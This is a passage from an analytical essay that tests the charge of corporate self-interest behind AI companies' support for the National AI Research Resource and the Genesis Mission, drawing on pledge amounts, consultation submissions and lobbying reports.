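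Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, lists the donors. Nvidia pledged the most, followed by AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, and AMP and Emerald AI $100 million each. Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron each promised $50 million. For the companies whose pilot gifts appear above, the comparison looks like this:

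| Company | NAIRR pilot, 2024 | Genesis Mission, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million over two years | $1 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits, plus model access and tools | Not among the eleven donors |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million | $200 million |
| Anthropic | Model access for ten researchers | $150 million over three years |
| Meta | Access to Llama models | Not among the eleven donors |

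The companies' totals are hard to compare because their pledges cover different periods and Nvidia's covers more than academic computing. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the money will support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, and that Nvidia has not said how it will divide the sum. Even so, the pledge averages $200 million a year, 13 times Nvidia's annual contribution to the pilot.

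Some of the October money may also not be new. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had already announced on 22 July that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. Google Cloud (2026) was then offering $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. OpenAI was offering $7 million, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI commits $7 million to boost US scientific research through AI* (2026), so its pledge grew almost thirtyfold in eleven weeks.

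These companies had become much richer since 2024, which must explain part of the increase. The Genesis Mission, whose consortium supports more than 15 agencies, also brings them closer to potential federal customers. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists the company's $150 million pledge on 8 October and, less than three weeks later, an agreement giving government partners a 40% discount on Claude. Anthropic was clearly trying to sell to the government while giving to it, though the timing does not prove that one led to the other.

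University researchers can benefit from Genesis too. OpenAI's July offer included $4 million of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities. But the department was only then extending the programme's consortium to academic institutions. In July the consortium consisted of the department's 17 national laboratories, five nuclear security sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies.

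Companies also have a larger part in the research itself. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for a $293 million round of Genesis funding. More companies took part in the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

The NAIRR pilot invited researchers and teachers to propose their own projects, and from the start it supported work on making AI safe and trustworthy as well as on using AI in other sciences. Genesis directs its resources towards national scientific challenges. Either programme could suit a researcher who wants to use Claude to design a better battery, but NAIRR is a much better fit for studying Claude's flaws.

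## The charge of self-interest, tested against the record

In response to the 2021 consultation, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study how technology affects society, advised the task force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure. They argued that, in the short and medium term, the government could get computing on this scale only by licensing it from the large technology companies. A programme meant to weaken those companies' hold on AI would therefore pay them and make them harder to regulate.

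The institutes also thought compute was the wrong thing to buy, because much important research on AI comes from legal scholars, anthropologists, historians and community groups, who need few GPUs. The institutes suggested spending the money on scholarships and fellowships in neglected fields, and on consulting the communities that AI had harmed most.

A few people have made most of this case. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now signed the 2021 submission and returned to the subject after the pilot began. In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?* (2024), they accepted that renting from cloud companies was a pragmatic way to start, but expected it to entrench those companies. They also criticised the gifts to the pilot because several donors could limit their use to certain institutions or kinds of work. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), Myers West said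 such offers often came with "some strings attached".

Researchers who wanted NAIRR, including three members of Stanford HAI, answered the charge of concentration in an opinion piece in The Hill. They argued that companies already dominated AI research and that failing to build a public resource would make this worse. People with PhDs in AI had been as likely to enter academia as industry a decade earlier, but by the time of the piece they were twice as likely to join a company, which could then direct or veto their research.

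This support came from well beyond Stanford. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, among the bill's endorsers and reports that the full committee has passed the bill. Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern and the University of Florida sent comments to OSTP and NSF in 2021, as did Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, though these comments were not necessarily endorsements.

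Researchers' support is good evidence that NAIRR met a real need, but it doesn't show much about why the companies backed it, because a programme can help researchers and still be good business for its suppliers. Universities also stood to gain, since they would receive the computing.

### What each motive predicts

The critics' case combines several ways in which a company could gain from NAIRR. They would lead it to behave differently:

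| Motive | What a company would do |
|---|---|
| Sales to the government | Ask for rented cloud computing instead of government-owned machines |
| Lock-in | Give credits and training tied to its own products |
| Talent, findings and free testing | Seek recruits, feedback or research on its own products |
| Goodwill | Give little, publicise it and favour uncontroversial research |
| Public benefit | Support computing it does not control and research that scrutinises it |

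A company can have more than one of these motives, and some actions fit several of them.

### Public money for cloud and chip companies

If Congress had funded the full plan, NAIRR's operator would have paid contracted suppliers for the computing that researchers used. Cloud companies would have kept some of the money and spent some on chips. Myers West described this route in Marketplace, with the money going first to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and then to Nvidia.

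Kak and West put the subsidy to the cloud market at $2.25 billion. This is too high, because the task force meant that sum to cover machines at universities and laboratories as well, and never fixed the cloud's share. Kak and West also report that the plan capped contracts at $200 million per provider over six years, or about $33 million a year. Amazon had pledged $35 billion for its data centres in Virginia alone, so NAIRR's contracts were too small to matter much to it, unless it hoped they would lead to other federal work.

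Amazon's and Microsoft's own words show that they were clearly selling. AI Now Institute and Data & Society quoted a senior Amazon Web Services executive who welcomed NAIRR and promised that the company's cloud would bring "unrivaled scalability". Microsoft used Azure as its example throughout its submission. But Microsoft also accepted that institutions would keep their own machines, a milder position than one would expect from a company interested only in sales.

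We can infer little about Nvidia's motives from the choice between renting and owning, because both cloud companies and public supercomputing centres buy its chips. We can't judge OpenAI's motives this way at all, because it rented its computing and sent the task force no proposals.

The charge of self-interest is hardest to sustain against Anthropic, which recommended commercial clouds although it bought cloud services and sold none. Amazon and Google invested in the company only after it had sent its 2021 and 2022 comments, so their money cannot explain those. The investments could have influenced Clark's testimony in 2024, but he was still asking for much the same things as Anthropic had before them. A government cluster of 100,000 GPUs would also have competed with Anthropic for scarce chips.

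In its defence, Anthropic asked for open bidding, which would have stopped officials from simply handing the work to a favoured company. But it would not have done much about market concentration. NSF already had a portal, CloudBank, through which researchers could use commercial clouds. According to Kak and West, the four on offer were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Bidding among such companies decides which of them gets paid, and perhaps lowers the price, but the money still goes to a large incumbent.

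There were also practical reasons to prefer the cloud. John Etchemendy of Stanford, who helped start the campaign for NAIRR, thought a government supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years", while cloud companies kept buying new equipment. He had nothing to sell, so his agreement with Anthropic makes the company's advice look more like an ordinary technical judgement.

This argument is strongest for a programme that has to start quickly. Over several years, the cost of renting matters more. Stanford's own group had noted that owning is cheaper when machines are almost always busy, as they would be in a shared resource that researchers constantly queue to use. New York chose ownership for its Empire AI project, with $275 million from the state and $125 million from private donors, partly to build a computing centre for a group of universities.

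AI Now and Data & Society were too pessimistic in 2021 when they wrote that there was no plausible alternative to the technology companies. The NAIRR pilot has relied partly on government supercomputers, and two university centres will run its new operations centre. The cloud companies have not received the large federal contracts that the critics expected. This outcome does not show what the companies hoped for when they first backed the plan.

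### Lock-in

Lock-in takes longer to benefit the provider. A student with free credits writes code that relies on one provider's storage and tools. When the credits run out, moving the project means rewriting some of the code and learning another system, so the student may spend the next grant with the same provider. The student may later recommend that provider to an employer with a much bigger budget.

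AI Now Institute and Data & Society stressed that cloud companies own the tools and research environments as well as the machines. Microsoft's donated credits fit this concern because they worked only on Azure, and the company had also urged the government to train researchers in current industry tools. But Microsoft had advised NAIRR to use several cloud providers, which a company trying to keep researchers on its own cloud would be unlikely to recommend.

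The best evidence that switching away from a supplier can be difficult is the trouble researchers had with the AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. A researcher who learns on Nvidia's chips would face similar work when moving to AMD's, even after changing cloud provider. However, most AI researchers already used Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's gift probably strengthened an existing habit.

OpenAI and Anthropic had less to gain in this way. A researcher who uses a model to sort documents can often switch to a competitor's with small changes to the code. Switching isn't possible for a researcher studying Claude in particular, but that is because Claude is the subject of the research. Meta's Llama models create the least dependence, since researchers can download them and run them on any suitable machine.

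No company wrote that it wanted lock-in, so this motive is inferred from incentives. To test it, we would need to know how many researchers kept paying for Azure or Nvidia's cloud after their free allocation ended. NSF's project counts do not cover this.

### Talent, findings and free testing

Companies can also benefit by hiring the researchers, learning what they discover or getting them to find faults in products. The documents support this motive most clearly for Nvidia, which wrote that it would use researchers' insights to improve its technology. Microsoft offered researchers the chance to work with its scientists, which could help it find recruits, but it did not give recruitment as a reason.

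The prospect of free testing alone is a poor explanation for why OpenAI gave credits through NAIRR. The credits mostly supported research on safety, evaluation and social impacts, which could have given the company free tests of its models. But academics who find a serious flaw usually want to publish it, and OpenAI could have kept such findings private by hiring testers under contract.

Anthropic's gift doesn't fit this motive well. Ten climate researchers might have told the company how useful Claude was for their work, but they were unlikely to learn much about its safety. Anthropic's earlier proposals fit better, because a public cluster would have trained people to build very large models, and the company needs such people. Clark presented the cluster as a way to learn these skills outside a company, but some of those trained there would surely have joined companies anyway, since many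 AI researchers were already leaving academia.

Still, a company interested only in recruits would not need academics to build systems on industry's scale and criticise the company's own. Those systems could also have reduced demand for Claude, since researchers with their own large models would have less reason to pay for access. Anthropic had no commercial model to protect in 2021 and 2022, so the proposal posed little risk to its business. Clark's support is more convincing because he repeated the main idea in 2024, when Claude was on sale, although he was asking for money that Congress was unlikely to provide soon.

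### Goodwill, regulation and the research agenda

A company that helps NSF becomes a government partner, and officials may be reluctant to act against a partner. AI Now and Data & Society were more worried about the claim that America was in a technological race with China. Supporters used that claim to justify NAIRR, and companies could also use it to argue that regulating them would help China.

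NAIRR's supporters did cite global competition. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published a letter in which a coalition asked the House to pass the CREATE AI Act. The coalition argued that lowering the cost of entering AI research was worthwhile in itself, and that global competition made it more important. Companies may have believed this, and universities made similar arguments, so citing competition does not by itself show that anyone wanted to avoid regulation.

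Small gifts that bring a lot of publicity are a better sign that a company wants goodwill, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta fit this pattern more closely than Microsoft or Nvidia. Anthropic appeared beside much larger donors at the launch in return for helping ten researchers. Meta offered models that anyone could already download. Anthropic also chose to support climate research, which kept its gift away from the kind of research most likely to lead to criticism of Claude. These facts are on record, but the motive is an inference. Anthropic may simply have thought that climate change was important.

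Anthropic's support for government testing and its early lobbying for NIST, the federal standards agency, count against the idea that it wanted research to replace regulation. Clark hoped NAIRR would lead to "lightweight" rules, but he also expected it to help officials learn more about what companies were doing.

If the companies wanted protection, they got little. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 that took its models offline, and that the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model. A different administration was in charge by then, so the companies may still have hoped for goodwill in 2024.

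The critics also feared that companies would shape what academics study. If funding and prestige go to projects that need huge amounts of computing, researchers will choose more of those projects and depend more on whoever owns the machines. Meredith Whittaker, another signatory of the 2021 submission, makes this argument in an essay summarised in Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research*. She compares the industry's influence on academic AI to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War.

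OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft steered research to some extent through their gifts to the pilot, since each favoured certain subjects or teams. But choosing a few projects to support is far from controlling a field, and by favouring safety research, OpenAI even encouraged criticism of its own products.

A company that wanted control would also do better to fund professors directly than to support a public programme where researchers propose their own projects. When Stanford HAI urged the government to fund NAIRR, it argued that without public support, academics would rely more on private money, which often goes to short-term applications. On this view, a well-funded NAIRR would weaken the companies' influence. The pilot's effect is more mixed because it depends on the companies' gifts.

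A simpler explanation is that NAIRR did not threaten the leading companies. Kak and West doubted that even $2.6 billion could compete with the industry's spending. They meant this as a criticism of the plan, but it also helps explain why companies with a large lead could support a programme intended to narrow it. This is also an inference, and it fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic asked for a much larger programme than the task force proposed.

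### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying reports offer a check on the companies' public statements. Companies that lobby the federal government must file these reports every quarter, listing the issues they discussed and how much they spent. ProPublica notes that it can be hard to tell what an organisation spent on a particular piece of lobbying, because the law requires only a rounded total. The reports also do not give a company's position on each bill, so an entry can mean the company supported the bill, opposed it or wanted changes.

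Anthropic's earliest lobbying is the most informative. Raw Story reports that the company spent $210,000 in the first nine months of 2023, lobbying for more NIST funding and for the CREATE AI Act. Because the list was so short, NAIRR must have been a real priority. Both requests would have helped people outside the company study or test AI. OpenAI reported no lobbying in those months.

OpenAI took an interest in the bill later. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the bill among four named in reports by OpenAI's outside lobbyists. One of them, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to the bill's sponsor, Senator Heinrich. That background would have helped OpenAI reach Heinrich's office, but it does not show what the company asked for. *AI Lobby Expands* provides better evidence of OpenAI's position, reporting that the company publicly backed a 2024 Senate bill providing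 for a NAIRR programme manager.

Microsoft also lobbied on the CREATE AI Act, although it left the bill out of its launch statement. Its *Lobbying Report* (2024), filed that October, lists the bill among 37 entries on the computer industry alone. Others include cloud computing policy and government procurement, which both matter to a company that wants to sell Azure to the government. But the filing is so broad, covering even a high-speed railway, that their appearance together proves nothing. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2025), filed in July of that year, lists the new House version of the bill, so the company was still interested, but we can't tell how much effort it made.

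Anthropic left NAIRR out of its March 2025 recommendations for the AI Action Plan, but it apparently kept lobbying on the subject that year. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports, includes the CREATE AI Act among the bills Anthropic lobbied on in the third quarter, but lists it as the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which had already lapsed. Anthropic may have copied the entry from an older report, so this is only modest evidence.

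More recent reports are less specific about NAIRR or leave it out. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists only broad topics such as AI, copyright and cloud computing for the last quarter of 2025, when the company spent $890,000. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Nvidia was lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 on export controls, which affect where it can sell its chips.

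Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million in that quarter, about 22 times its quarterly average in the first nine months of 2023. It named several bills but did not mention NAIRR or the CREATE AI Act, though a general entry on AI legislation could cover them. The only federal research programme it named was the Genesis Mission, whose funding it listed among its interests in the 2027 budget.
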